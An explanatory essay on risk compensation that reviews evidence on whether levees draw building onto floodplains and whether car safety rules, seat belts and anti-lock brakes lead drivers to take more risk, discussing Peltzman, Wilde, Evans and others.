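Vinnakota and Ziff found that insurance take-up fell after a levee was built but did not fall further when the Federal Emergency Management Agency "accredited" it, or formally accepted that it met the standard. The price of insurance and the duty to buy it change only at accreditation, so households seem to have responded to the levee itself. Prices and rules may still matter, because accreditation makes insurance cheaper, which should attract buyers, but also ends the duty to have it, which should lead some households to drop it, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

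Giving up insurance can be a sensible response to a levee. Suppose a policy costs $1,000 a year and covers average flood losses of $1,000 a year. If a levee cuts those losses to $300 and the price stays the same, the policy becomes poor value. A well-informed family may then cancel it, and so will a family that thinks the levee stops every flood. Researchers cannot use insurance figures to tell these families apart. If the levee fails, both will have to pay for their own repairs unless the government helps.

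### What people behind levees believe

Asking residents is a more direct way to find out whether they misjudge the danger. In 2012, Ludy and Kondolf published a survey of people living behind levees in California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, where land can flood very badly if a levee fails. According to Ferdous and colleagues, the residents ignored this residual risk or greatly underestimated it. Vinnakota and Ziff cite the survey as qualitative evidence that homeowners systematically misunderstand the risk that remains after a levee is built. Residents in north-eastern Italy similarly tended to agree that their flood works had eliminated the possibility of serious damage.

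A survey of people behind levees cannot show that the levees caused their beliefs, because they might have been just as mistaken without one. There is good evidence that many people on unprotected floodplains also give flood risk too little weight. Ostriker and Russo (2022) found in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* that building rules in Florida led developers to raise more new houses above flood level. This reduced expected damage by 3% of the average home's value, but buyers paid nothing extra for it. Some buyers may have been counting on public aid, but many probably did not think about floods at all. Researchers would have to question the same residents before and after a levee was built to isolate its effect, or compare them with similar people across the river who have no levee.

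If levees make people careless, the death rate should be higher behind them when a flood gets through. Ferdous and colleagues tested this with data from the 2017 flood in Bangladesh. In the countryside, 3 per 100,000 people died in the protected area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected area. In the towns, the rate was 2 per 100,000 behind the stronger levee and 1 per 100,000 behind the weaker one. The water covered a similar share of the land in protected and unprotected areas, so the extent of the flooding does not explain the difference.

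Given the populations of the four areas, these rates amount to about three deaths in each of the better protected places and one or two in each of the others, so a single accident, such as a boat capsizing, could have produced the difference. Ferdous and colleagues urge caution because the places also differed in literacy and other ways that may affect who survives a flood. They also note that the protected areas suffered less damage in ordinary years and had seen more economic growth.

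### Total losses

A study of the Sny Island levee district, on the Mississippi in Illinois and Missouri, comes closest to a full account of how one levee system affects flood damage. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, Nicholas Pinter and his co-authors modelled floods of four sizes, from one that occurs every two years on average to one that occurs every 400. They modelled each flood with and without the levees and allowed for levee failure. On average, the levees prevented about $51 million of damage a year, mainly to farming.

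The benefit was unevenly spread. For up to a third of the homes behind the levees, and 22% of the commercial buildings, the expected damage was higher with the levees than without them, because a levee failure does so much harm. The levees also pushed water onto neighbouring areas, raising floods in the town of Hannibal, Missouri, by as much as 8 feet. This kind of displacement may be common on large rivers. *A river ran through it* estimates that levees across the United States have exposed slightly more floodplain to flooding than they have cut off from it, and that the land cut off is concentrated along small streams.

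A third of the homes face a higher risk because of how water moves when a levee fails. That risk would exist even if nobody had changed their behaviour, so it is a drawback of levees but not evidence of the levee effect. The $51 million figure, by contrast, may leave out some of the levee effect, because it compares the present buildings with and without a levee, and some of them may be there only because of the levee.

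In the imaginary town that grew from 100 homes to 333, for example, floods cost each home an average of $5,000 a year without the levee and $1,500 with it.

| | Yearly loss with 100 homes | Yearly loss with 333 homes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the levee | $500,000 | $1,665,000 |
| With the levee | $150,000 | $500,000 |

If the levee attracted all the new homes, the town has gone from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and its expected loss has not fallen. An engineer who visits after the town has grown will compare only the two figures on the right and conclude that the levee prevents about $1.2 million of damage a year. The estimate that levees on the lower Mississippi prevented more than $110 billion of damage in 2011 may overstate their benefit for the same reason, since some of that property may have been there because of the levees.

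Researchers have tried to fill this gap with simulations in which the population responds. Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020) simulated the whole European Union in *The safe development paradox*. In each region, the government raises its flood defences if the expected savings exceed the cost. Some governments consider this only after a flood, others every six years. Households decide whether to seal existing homes against water or elevate new ones. People move towards protected areas and away from recently flooded ones.

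In a simulation by Haer and colleagues, extreme floods did considerably more damage when governments provided high levels of protection, especially in large cities. The simulation is set up to show how this can happen while average yearly damage falls. The levee effect is partly an assumption of the model, because the researchers based people's movement on earlier studies and, in one version, had households steadily forget about floods in years without one. The model can therefore help estimate the damage such behaviour would cause, but it cannot confirm that people behave this way.

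Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation*, tested how far such results depend on their assumptions. They simulated an idealised community and a real stretch of coast, varying many of the inputs to see which mattered. In the idealised community, the strength of the levee effect depended heavily on population growth and on how the levee might fail. On the real coast, household behaviour, including how strongly people dislike risk, mattered more. This makes it hard to give a single figure for the offset, because researchers know much less about how house buyers think than engineers can learn by inspecting a levee.

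Historical records offer a rough check on whether better protection generally leads to bigger disasters. Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025) studied 1,729 European floods between 1950 and 2020 in *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*. For each flood, they estimated what the damage would have been if one factor, such as the economy or the strength of the defences, had stayed as it was in 1950. Economic growth alone almost quadrupled the losses, but people and property became much less vulnerable, which cut losses by 63%, and better defences cut all types of harm by 14–21%. Deaths per decade fell nearly fivefold, and losses as a share of the economy fell to about a third of their 1950s level.

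Local changes in land use, together with shifts in the structure of the economy, added only 6% to flood losses in Europe. If better defences had led to a surge of building on floodplains, it should have shown up in the effects of land use. The study covers only floods that got past defences, so it leaves out the damage that defences prevented completely. But it does not compare places with and without levees, and a total for the whole continent could hide a serious levee effect in some towns.

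Levees have probably raised total losses in some places. In Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh that Ferdous and colleagues describe, new levees in 1964 attracted many settlers, and about 6,000 people died when a cyclone sent water over the levees in 1970. But nobody knows how many of the settlers would otherwise have lived on land that was just as exposed. None of these studies shows that levees raise total losses in general, and the European record makes it unlikely that they usually do. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that levees attract building and so make the rare flood that gets past them more destructive.

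### What weakens the effect

The levee effect in the United States seems to have been reversing since the late 1970s, according to a study by Ding and colleagues, who credit laws and regulations that limit building on floodplains. The timing is consistent with that explanation, because most communities joined the national flood insurance programme, which has building rules, in the late 1970s and 1980s. But the timing is also consistent with a change in where levees were built. The Army Corps' levee construction had peaked in the 1960s, and the later levees may have protected different kinds of land, or land that was already built up.

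The building rules work where they apply. Ostriker and Russo compared land in Florida just inside the first official flood zones with land just outside. The early maps were crude, so the danger was much the same on both sides of the line, but the rules applied on only one. The regulated side had 9% less development. Using these results in a model of the housing market, they estimated that the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%. A quarter of that reduction came from people building elsewhere, and the rest came from raising the houses that were still built in the zone.

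Those rules can lapse behind a levee. Larry Buss, who chaired an Army Corps committee on flood-proofing, explains in *Unnatural Disaster* that once a levee meets the insurance programme's requirements, floodplain management behind it ends and new development can go ahead as if the floodplain no longer existed. If most of the benefit in Florida came from raised houses, ending the rules removes the precaution that would help most when the levee fails. Haer and colleagues similarly found in their European simulation that policies encouraging households to flood-proof their homes largely counteracted the extra damage from the levee effect. A government could keep the building rules in force behind levees and still let people live there.

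But Ostriker and Russo estimate that raising a house, as the rules require, adds 25% to the cost of building it. The requirement is the same across a zone where some land is far more dangerous than the rest, so it forces some owners to pay for precautions they hardly need and still allows too much building in the worst places. They calculate that the rules achieve at best about a tenth of the possible gain, and that a charge matched to each house's flood risk would be worth more than $2,700 per new house.

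Insurance prices could act as such a charge. Since 2021, the federal programme has based prices more closely on each property's own risk, including its distance from a levee and the risk that remains despite the levee. A family behind a levee would see the danger in its yearly bill. But owners behind an accredited levee don't have to buy the insurance, and those who think the levee has ended the danger are the least likely to ask for a quote. Ostriker and Russo report that nationwide only about 2% of homeowners outside the official flood zones have a policy. Risk-based prices will probably do little to limit building behind accredited levees unless owners there have to insure.

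Withdrawing public money can have a much larger effect. In the 1980s, the United States stopped providing federal flood insurance, disaster aid and infrastructure money in certain coastal areas, but did not ban building there. Hannah Druckenmiller and four co-authors compared these areas with others that had similar land, flood risk and development before the policy began. Resources for the Future's *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* (2024) reports that the areas without federal support now have 83% fewer buildings per acre. Neighbouring areas had 37% higher densities than comparable land elsewhere, according to Claims Journal's *Removing U.S. Subsidies Curbed Building in Climate Risk Zones, Study Finds* (2024), so some of the building appears to have moved there. These neighbouring areas also suffered less flood damage, because the undeveloped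 land beside them absorbed some of the water.

This is strong evidence that public support draws people to dangerous coasts, though it was not a test of levees, and the government withdrew several kinds of support at once. The policy cut built-up land by more than half in six states, but development increased in some others, possibly because state and local governments replaced the lost subsidies. The policy also had social harms, as rents rose relative to incomes and the share of Black residents in the designated areas fell by 29%. According to PreventionWeb's *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation*, the policy is designed to prevent new building and would not help existing residents move away. Congress extended the programme in November 2024, and it now covers 3.8 million acres.

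Towns can also use their existing powers to limit building on floodplains. A survey of 500 New Jersey towns, which Grist describes, found that more than 120 had stopped building on their floodplains altogether, mostly by changing zoning or refusing permits. In North Carolina, however, Hino (2024) found that more than ten new homes went up on floodplains for every one that the authorities bought and removed between 1996 and 2017. The state still looks successful by Agopian and colleagues' measure, because it had only a quarter as many new floodplain homes as random building would have produced.

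Governments can also avoid much of the problem by choosing more carefully where to build levees. Pinter proposes in UC Davis' article that a levee makes sense when the buildings it protects are close together, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento passes this test, but nearby Natomas fails it because the area was largely undeveloped until it got what Pinter calls a "field-of-dreams levee". But a developer who knows the test has a reason to build first and ask for the levee later, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

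## Why a protected person might take more risk

Property records show that people build behind levees, but rarely why. Researchers who study driving have argued about motives for much longer. They disagree on whether someone who drives faster in a safer car is sensibly trading some of the added safety for speed, returning to a preferred level of risk, or overestimating how much the car protects them.

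### Better brakes and cheaper speed

The psychologists Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, described a driver as comparing the length of clear road ahead with the shorter distance the car needs to stop. They thought drivers keep the ratio between the two constant. Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop and its driver likes to have 60 metres clear. If better brakes cut the stopping distance to 20 metres, the driver soon learns this and is comfortable with 40 metres, so he follows the next car more closely. Gibson and Crooks concluded that better brakes do not in themselves make driving safer.

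But keeping the ratio constant doesn't necessarily keep the risk constant. The driver used to have 30 metres to spare and now has 20, so a moment's inattention is more dangerous. In other situations the better brakes may still leave him safer. Evans's 1991 chapter quotes a 1949 reply by Smeed, another early writer on road accidents. Smeed agreed that drivers would tend to use better roads to go faster, but saw no reason why the number of accidents should always end up exactly the same as before.

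In Sam Peltzman's economic theory, drivers want "driving intensity", which includes speed, thrills and anything else that makes a trip quicker or more enjoyable but also more dangerous. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes this as a "demand for risk" that depends on the wish to earn more and on the expected cost of a crash. A padded dashboard makes death less likely at any given speed. Peltzman's driver therefore gives up less safety by going faster than before, and so chooses to speed up.

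Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, points out that Peltzman's theory does not predict how much more risk a protected driver will take. The driver will be in more danger than if he had kept to his old habits, but he may well be in less danger than before he had the safety feature. Vrolix adds that a later economist widened the idea of driving intensity to cover other choices that a researcher measuring only speed would miss, such as driving in bad weather, driving while tired or drunk, and letting a teenager take the car.

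The same reasoning applies when protection is removed. In a 2023 post for Econlib, the economist David Henderson recalls driving his family at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his daughter, about seven, wanted to take off her seat belt to fetch a book from the back. Her parents agreed, but Henderson slowed to 55 and watched the road more carefully until she had finished.

Peltzman studied car safety rules and found no net fall in driver deaths. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only how large the response is in particular cases. This is true of many of them, but Evans also doubts that ordinary drivers weigh speed against danger in the way the theory requires.

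### A driver choosing a speed

An invented example shows why the size of the response is so hard to predict. A driver picks the speed v that makes this sum as large as possible:

bv − cv² − hv²

The first term, bv, is the value of arriving sooner. The second, cv², covers the costs of speed other than crashes, such as fuel and strain. The third, hv², is the harm the driver can expect to suffer in crashes, where h is the danger at a given speed. The costs grow faster than the benefit as he speeds up, so beyond some point going faster is no longer worth it. The best speed is

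v = b / (2(c + h))

With c = 1 and b = 2 for simplicity, the driver's best speed is 1/(1 + h), and the expected harm at that speed is h/(1 + h)². His net benefit is also 1/(1 + h). If a safety device halved h and he kept to his old speed, his expected harm would also halve.

| Danger h | Speed, and net benefit | Expected harm | Change in harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 2 | From 0.20 to 0.33 | From 0.160 to 0.222 | Up 39% | 178% |
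| From 1 to 0.5 | From 0.50 to 0.67 | From 0.250 to 0.222 | Down 11% | 78% |
| From 0.1 to 0.05 | From 0.91 to 0.95 | From 0.083 to 0.045 | Down 45% | 10% |

The device is equally effective in all three rows, and the driver has the same tastes and makes no mistakes. The rows differ in how much the fear of a crash was slowing him down. When h is 4, danger accounts for four-fifths of his reason to drive slowly. Halving the danger removes much of that reason, and he speeds up by two-thirds. When h is 0.1, fuel and strain were already the main limits on his speed, so he goes only 5% faster and keeps nearly all of the extra safety.

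Henderson compares the offset to shopping. When the price of something falls, people buy more of it, but they don't necessarily spend more on it. If the price of coffee halves, a household's coffee bill rises only if it drinks more than twice as much. In the driver's case, h corresponds to the price and expected harm to the bill. The measure raises expected harm only when h starts above about 1.41. At that value, the driver's added risk cancels the whole safety gain, and below it, only part of the gain is lost.

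A regulator therefore can't predict from economic theory alone whether a device will save many lives, few or none. The regulator also needs to know what was limiting people's behaviour before the device arrived. Rune Elvik, a road safety researcher whose work Vrolix reviews, argues similarly that drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow are likely to speed up once it is wider, while drivers who never paid attention to a danger have no reason to drive differently when it shrinks.

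A different formula would give different figures, and real drivers may not follow any formula closely. Evans notes that people who wait for a slow lift and then amble to their cars are unlikely to start weighing seconds against the risk of death once they are driving. He also cites a survey taken one August in Kuwait, in which 30% of car occupants were driving around just to keep cool in the air conditioning. A drunk driver is even less like the careful calculator the model assumes. But the example works even if drivers calculate nothing, as long as they slow down when driving feels more dangerous and speed up when it feels less so, as some plainly do.

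### Better off without fewer deaths

In the top row of the table, the driver's expected harm rises by 39%, yet he is better off. At his old speed of 0.20, the device would have cut his expected harm from 0.16 to 0.08 and raised his net benefit from 0.20 to 0.28. Driving faster raises his net benefit to 0.33, because he values the extra speed more than the safety he gives up.

Henderson told Peltzman, at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, that driving more intensely is itself a benefit, if only because it saves time. Peltzman was asking whether the safety rules had achieved their stated goal of reducing deaths and injuries, but a rule can fail by that standard and still make drivers better off. Someone who thinks a government should protect people from their own choices will give less weight to the time saved, but it is still wrong to treat every offset as pure waste.

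The argument applies only to risks that the driver bears himself. Suppose his speed also exposes pedestrians to an expected harm of 2v², which he ignores. A padded dashboard protects only him. When he speeds up from 0.20 to 0.33, the harm to pedestrians rises from 0.08 to 0.22, an increase of about 0.14. His own gain is about 0.13, so the dashboard leaves drivers and pedestrians worse off in total.

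Better brakes could give a different result because they also protect people outside the car. If the brakes also halve the danger to pedestrians at any given speed, the harm to them rises only from 0.08 to 0.11, and the driver's gain is much larger than the pedestrians' loss. Another remedy is to make the driver pay for the injuries he causes. He would then take those injuries into account when choosing his speed, and a device that made him safer could no longer lower the total benefit to everyone.

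Economists call harm to other people an externality. In *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, Traynor notes that many studies find this harm rises after safety rules protect a product's users, while others find that users take more risk without harming others more. The car rules that Peltzman studied mostly protected the people inside, so much of the dispute over his work was about what happened to pedestrians and cyclists.

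### Overrating the protection

The driver in the example always knows how dangerous his car is. W. Kip Viscusi's theory of the lulling effect drops that assumption. Suppose a device halves the danger from 1 to 0.5, but the driver believes it has removed the danger. He then drives at a speed of 1 instead of the 0.67 that would be best for him. His expected harm doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, and his net benefit is 0.50, the same as before he had the device.

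Injuries can rise under both the lulling effect and Peltzman's theory, so the number of injuries doesn't distinguish them well. They differ more clearly in whether a safety device can leave a driver worse off by his own standards. It can under the lulling effect, because the driver overrates the device, but not under Peltzman's theory, in which he understands it.

Vrolix describes a related model from the psychologist Klebelsberg, who distinguished between how safe a road is and how safe it feels. In his model, safety falls when the feeling of safety grows more than safety itself. If a council clears the bushes from a junction, drivers can see further, but they may become so confident that they approach it much too fast. The speed example suggests that a measure can also backfire without such overconfidence. In the top row of the table, the driver judges the danger perfectly and harm still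 rises.

Viscusi developed his theory to explain why safety caps on medicines did not clearly reduce poisonings. He lists ways a cap can fail other than by making parents overconfident. For example, parents may leave it off simply because it is hard to open.

Peltzman's theory does not easily explain why safety caps on some medicines would make parents careless with medicines that lack them. A bottle without a safety cap is as dangerous as before, so a well-informed parent has no reason to relax about it. If parents do become careless with these bottles, some of them have probably misjudged which products are protected or have lost the habit of putting medicines away.

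People who feel safer because of a safety measure may be right. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, had 200 people try cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. The feature led them to think the lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. To show a lulling effect, researchers therefore need to compare how much safer people think a device is with how much safer it actually is.

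### Risk homeostasis and the Swedish roads

Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis holds that people return to a target level of risk. It allows for such misjudgements but treats most of them as temporary. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, each year's accidents affect how dangerous driving seems to the survivors, who then adjust how carefully they drive. This feedback can take a long time, so a new safety device may reduce accidents for a while.

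On this view, governments that want fewer accidents have to change how much risk people are willing to take. They can reduce the benefits of risky behaviour or increase its drawbacks, and do the reverse for safe behaviour. Wilde favoured rewarding people for going without an accident. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace safety programmes, which generally found incentives more effective than engineering improvements. This supports Wilde's advice more than his theory. On his theory, engineering should have no lasting effect, but incentives could be more effective even if engineering had one.

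Wilde's best-known evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, although many people had expected more crashes, and returned to their earlier level within about a year. Iceland's changeover followed a similar course. Wilde explained that drivers had overestimated the new danger and taken great care, then relaxed when they found the roads were safer than they had thought.

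The Swedish figures are good evidence that drivers respond to danger they can feel, but much weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. Once people were used to driving on the right, it was probably about as dangerous as driving on the left had been. The accident rate would therefore return to its old level under almost any theory, including one in which drivers never compensate for safety measures. A proper test requires a change that makes the roads permanently safer or more dangerous.

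### Objections and replies

Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, compared the theory with a wide range of accident records and found that none fitted it. He accepted that road users can cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure, but found this was not particularly common. He concluded that the theory should be rejected. In his 1991 chapter, he compared further debate about it to debating whether the earth is flat.

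One of Evans's arguments against Wilde uses the long-term fall in road deaths per mile travelled. The rate in the United States was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's claim is about risk per hour, and faster cars cover more miles in an hour, so the death rate per mile could fall while the rate per hour stayed the same. But speed can't account for a difference this large, because if cars averaged 20 miles an hour in 1921, they would have had to average about 200 in 1988 to keep the hourly risk constant. Better medical care explains some of the fall in deaths, though Evans thought no reasonable correction could bring the difference close to zero.

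He also points out that drivers often can't equalise their risks even if they want to. Most drivers know that junctions are far more dangerous than the road between them, but they can hardly make the two equally safe, just as a pilot can hardly make landing as safe as cruising. Wilde could answer that his theory concerns the average over all of a person's driving, not every moment. That would not explain the long-term decline, which is itself an average.

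Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, replied that Evans's seven cases did not justify such a bold conclusion. He argued that one was not inconsistent with his theory and that another was in error. More broadly, he argued that critics should not judge success by deaths per kilometre if the aim is for fewer people to die. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, accidents per kilometre fell greatly during the twentieth century, but accidents per head of population showed no downward trend after allowing for periods of high unemployment.

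He was right that the choice of measure matters. If a country halves its deaths per kilometre and its people drive twice as far, the same number die. But his theory refers to both the accident rate per hour and the rate per head, and these can't both stay constant when people spend more time on the road. If people drive twice as many hours at the same yearly risk per person, their risk per hour has halved. That would mean they had chosen to travel more, as Peltzman might expect, even though each hour was safer.

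Wilde had cited an article suggesting that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively, and that this appeared to cancel the protection for the driver. In 1998, Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety objected that he had left out the many studies that found significantly fewer driver deaths in such cars. They judged the theory "almost entirely lacking in empirical support".

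Wilde continued to defend the theory. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a later exchange with his critics Robertson and Pless, one of his arguments was that making one stretch of road safer might lead to more accidents elsewhere. If so, a study of the improved stretch alone would exaggerate the benefit. This is a reasonable warning about local studies, but such a shift can't explain a fall in the accident rate across a whole country.

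Evans also objected that most drivers would like to face no risk at all, and that people who drive fast want speed and excitement, not the chance of a crash. Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, explain that the theory does not require anyone to enjoy danger. A driver's target is the level of risk that comes with the most satisfying mix of speed, time saved and safety.

This answer creates a different difficulty, because a safety device usually changes the best mix. In the middle row of the speed example, the driver first chooses an expected harm of 0.25. After the device halves the danger, he chooses 0.222, although his tastes are the same. Both figures are his target in Wilde's sense, since each goes with the speed that suits him best. If the driver sets his target by weighing benefits against drawbacks, there is no general reason for it to stay the same when a device changes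 those drawbacks. Wilde would need to give some other reason for the target to stay constant.

### What would refute the theory

A theory with a movable target is hard to test unless someone can measure the target. Masliah, in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, summarises Elvik's complaint. If accidents do not fall after a safety measure, the theory's defenders can say that people have returned to their target. If accidents do fall, they can say that the target must have changed. Wilde, for example, holds that people accept less risk when unemployment is high, which could be true, but people without jobs also have less reason to drive.

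In *Do Safety Measures Really Work?*, McKenna (1985) lists four assumptions on which the theory depends, each of which could be tested separately. The theory assumes that people have a simple idea of their accident risk, that they can detect every change in it, that they can compensate completely given time, and that nothing can stop or discourage them from doing so. The second assumption looks especially doubtful, because an ordinary driver crashes so rarely that he could drive for years without noticing that his risk had fallen by a fifth.

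Safety features that drivers don't know about offer a useful test of Wilde's theory. Car makers have fitted steel beams inside doors to protect people in side crashes, and most drivers are unaware of them. If Wilde is right, the beams should save lives only for a time, because drivers will eventually notice that fewer people are being hurt and become less careful. Evans knew of no invisible improvement that had measurably changed behaviour. This fits the idea that people react only to changes they can see or feel, but it isn't conclusive, because a small, slow response could have escaped notice.

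To refute risk homeostasis outright, researchers would have to say beforehand what determines the target level of risk and how they will measure it. They could then study a permanent change that makes driving much safer while fines, wages and the other influences on the target stay the same. They would also have to count accidents to everyone on the road and wait long enough for drivers to notice the change. If accidents per hour of driving settled at a lower level, the theory would be wrong. If a defender then said that the target had moved for some unknown reason, the theory could no longer be used to predict accidents.

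Evans's long-term figures come close to meeting this test. They seem to fit the theory only if Americans in 1988 were willing to accept just a small fraction of the hourly risk that their grandparents accepted. Some fall in accepted risk is plausible, since richer people tend to spend more on safety. But no one has independently measured a fall that large, and safer cars and roads are a simpler explanation for much of the decline in Evans's figures. These objections do not refute the weaker idea that people take more risk when they feel safer, which Peltzman's theory already includes.

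### Hedlund's four conditions

James Hedlund reviewed the dispute in a lecture to an injury prevention conference in New Delhi in 2000 and asked when people are likely to compensate. He proposed four conditions and thought people were unlikely to compensate for a measure if any one of them was missing.

People must notice the measure. Drivers feel better brakes every time they slow down, but they never feel a beam inside the door.

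The measure must also affect the people it protects, by changing either the task or how safe they feel. A helmet may be uncomfortable, for example, and better brakes make a car easier to handle. In Paris, Aranguren and colleagues found that people stood closer to someone in a face mask when they believed the mask made infection less likely. Someone who thinks the mask is useless has no reason to move closer.

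This condition may explain why drivers seem to respond more to measures that prevent crashes than to measures that make crashes less harmful, a pattern Vrolix cites several studies for. A driver learns within days that his car grips the road better, but he gets no feedback from an airbag until he crashes. Evans adds that a likely but minor penalty influences drivers more than an unlikely disaster, so the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control their speed than the extra risk of death.

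People must also have a motive to change their behaviour. Better brakes let a driver go faster, which helps someone who is late for work but does little for someone out to enjoy the view. Motive is the hardest condition to judge in advance, and researchers who see no reaction can always say afterwards that people had none. Elvik criticised Wilde's theory for allowing the same kind of explanation for contrary evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people, before the measure takes effect, what they would gain from taking more risk.

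Finally, people can take more risk only if they are free to change their behaviour. Drivers usually are, because the police can enforce traffic laws only some of the time. A device that limits a lorry to 55 miles an hour stops the driver from responding to better brakes by going faster than that, but he can still follow too closely or look at his phone.

A levee often meets all four conditions, though a town can remove the last one by keeping its building rules in force behind it.

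## Road safety rules, racing cars and driver assistance

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring new cars to have seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman studied these rules in 1975, and the result he was most confident of was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). If he was right, other deaths fully offset the lives the rules saved. According to Econlib, he found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, a shift he tentatively attributed to more aggressive driving.

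### Peltzman's forecast and its critics

The rules applied to every new car in the country, so Peltzman had no unregulated drivers for comparison. He related past death rates to incomes and other variables, used these relationships to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and compared the prediction with the actual number of deaths.

With this method, a small error in the forecast makes a large difference to the offset. Suppose engineers expect the rules to cut the death rate by 10%, and the actual rate afterwards is 4.5 deaths per 100 million miles. If the model predicts a rate of 5.0 without the rules, the rules achieved the full 10% cut and the offset is 0%. If it predicts 4.5, the rules made no difference to the death rate and the offset is 100%.

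Joksch and Peltzman (1976), in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, argued over whether the forecast was reliable. H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them unstable, which he thought made them useless for prediction. He also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Peltzman's comparisons between places and his comparisons over time gave conflicting results about some of the main influences on deaths.

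Leon Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* argued that Peltzman had combined death rates that should have stayed separate and had used poor substitutes for direct measures of risky driving. When Robertson changed the model to correct for this, the results suggested that the rules had reduced deaths. Motorcycle deaths, for example, need to be separated from car deaths because if more people take up riding, more riders will die even if car drivers behave as before. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

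Some estimates of the benefit were no more trustworthy. Evans examined two much-cited studies of vehicle regulation, one of them by Robertson, that analysed the same data. One reported benefits he considered absurdly high, and the other reported none. He called the two studies "the triumph of zeal over science".

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph published that December, Peltzman (1975) concluded more modestly that the evidence was broadly consistent with drivers taking somewhat more risk, which could be true even if the rules had saved many lives. His claim of a full offset depends on a forecast that others could not reproduce, so it is weak evidence about how large the offset was.

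### Road deaths since the 1960s

The death rate on American roads was falling long before the rules. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) puts the average decline at 3% a year from 1920 to 2010 and finds no further improvement between 2010 and 2023. At that pace, the rate in 2010 would be about 6% of the rate in 1920. In 2025, deaths fell by 6.7% to an estimated 36,640, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles, the second-lowest rate on record, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

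A long decline like this can't settle the dispute about the 1960s rules. Deaths might have kept falling without them, as Peltzman's forecast implied, or the rules might be one reason the decline continued.

Road deaths can rise for other reasons while new driver aids are being introduced, which can make the aids look dangerous. In Texas, deaths rose by 19.5% between 2010 and 2018, while car makers were introducing automatic braking and other aids. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) attributes most of the rise to a 20% increase in the miles people drove. It estimates that heavier vehicles alone would have raised deaths by about 6%, less drink-driving would have cut them by about 7%, and the new driver aids would have cut them by about 2%.

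### Seat-belt laws

In crash tests that Maheshri and Winston cite, seat belts cut the risk of death by 45%. But a crash test can't show whether people who wear belts crash more often. Police accident reports can't show this either, because they leave out all the drivers who didn't crash. A driver's chance of dying on the road is the product of two numbers:

chance of death = chance of a crash × chance that the crash is fatal

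Suppose seat belts halve the chance that a crash is fatal, but drivers who wear them have 20% more crashes. Their risk of death falls to 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of its former level, a cut of 40% instead of 50%, so the extra crashes offset 20% of the expected benefit. Researchers who compare only people who have crashed will find the full 50% cut and miss the offset.

Studies of seat-belt laws avoid this problem by counting all the deaths in a state. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study is one of the better ones, because they had data on how many people in each state wore belts. They found that wider belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than the US road safety agency had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

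Their shortfall against the official estimate is not necessarily an offset. Suppose a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, and a law raises the share of drivers who wear one from 20% to 60%. If all drivers were equally likely to have a serious crash, deaths would fall by about 20%. But suppose the 40% who still refuse to wear a belt are twice as likely as the rest to have a serious crash. Deaths then fall by only about 14%, because the drivers at highest risk remain unbelted. Comparing 14% with 20% gives an apparent offset of about 30%, although nobody has driven differently.

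Other studies of belts are less favourable. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) cites research on New Jersey's law which found that injuries became less severe but accidents more frequent, and a study which found that belt laws increased deaths both inside and outside cars. The increase inside cars is hard to explain by risk compensation alone. If a belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45%, people who start wearing one would need to have over 80% more serious crashes before more of them died.

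### Anti-lock brakes in taxis and private cars

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, which lets the driver keep steering. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, describes a Munich study that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes. This was an unusually strong design, because more careful drivers could not choose the cars with anti-lock brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

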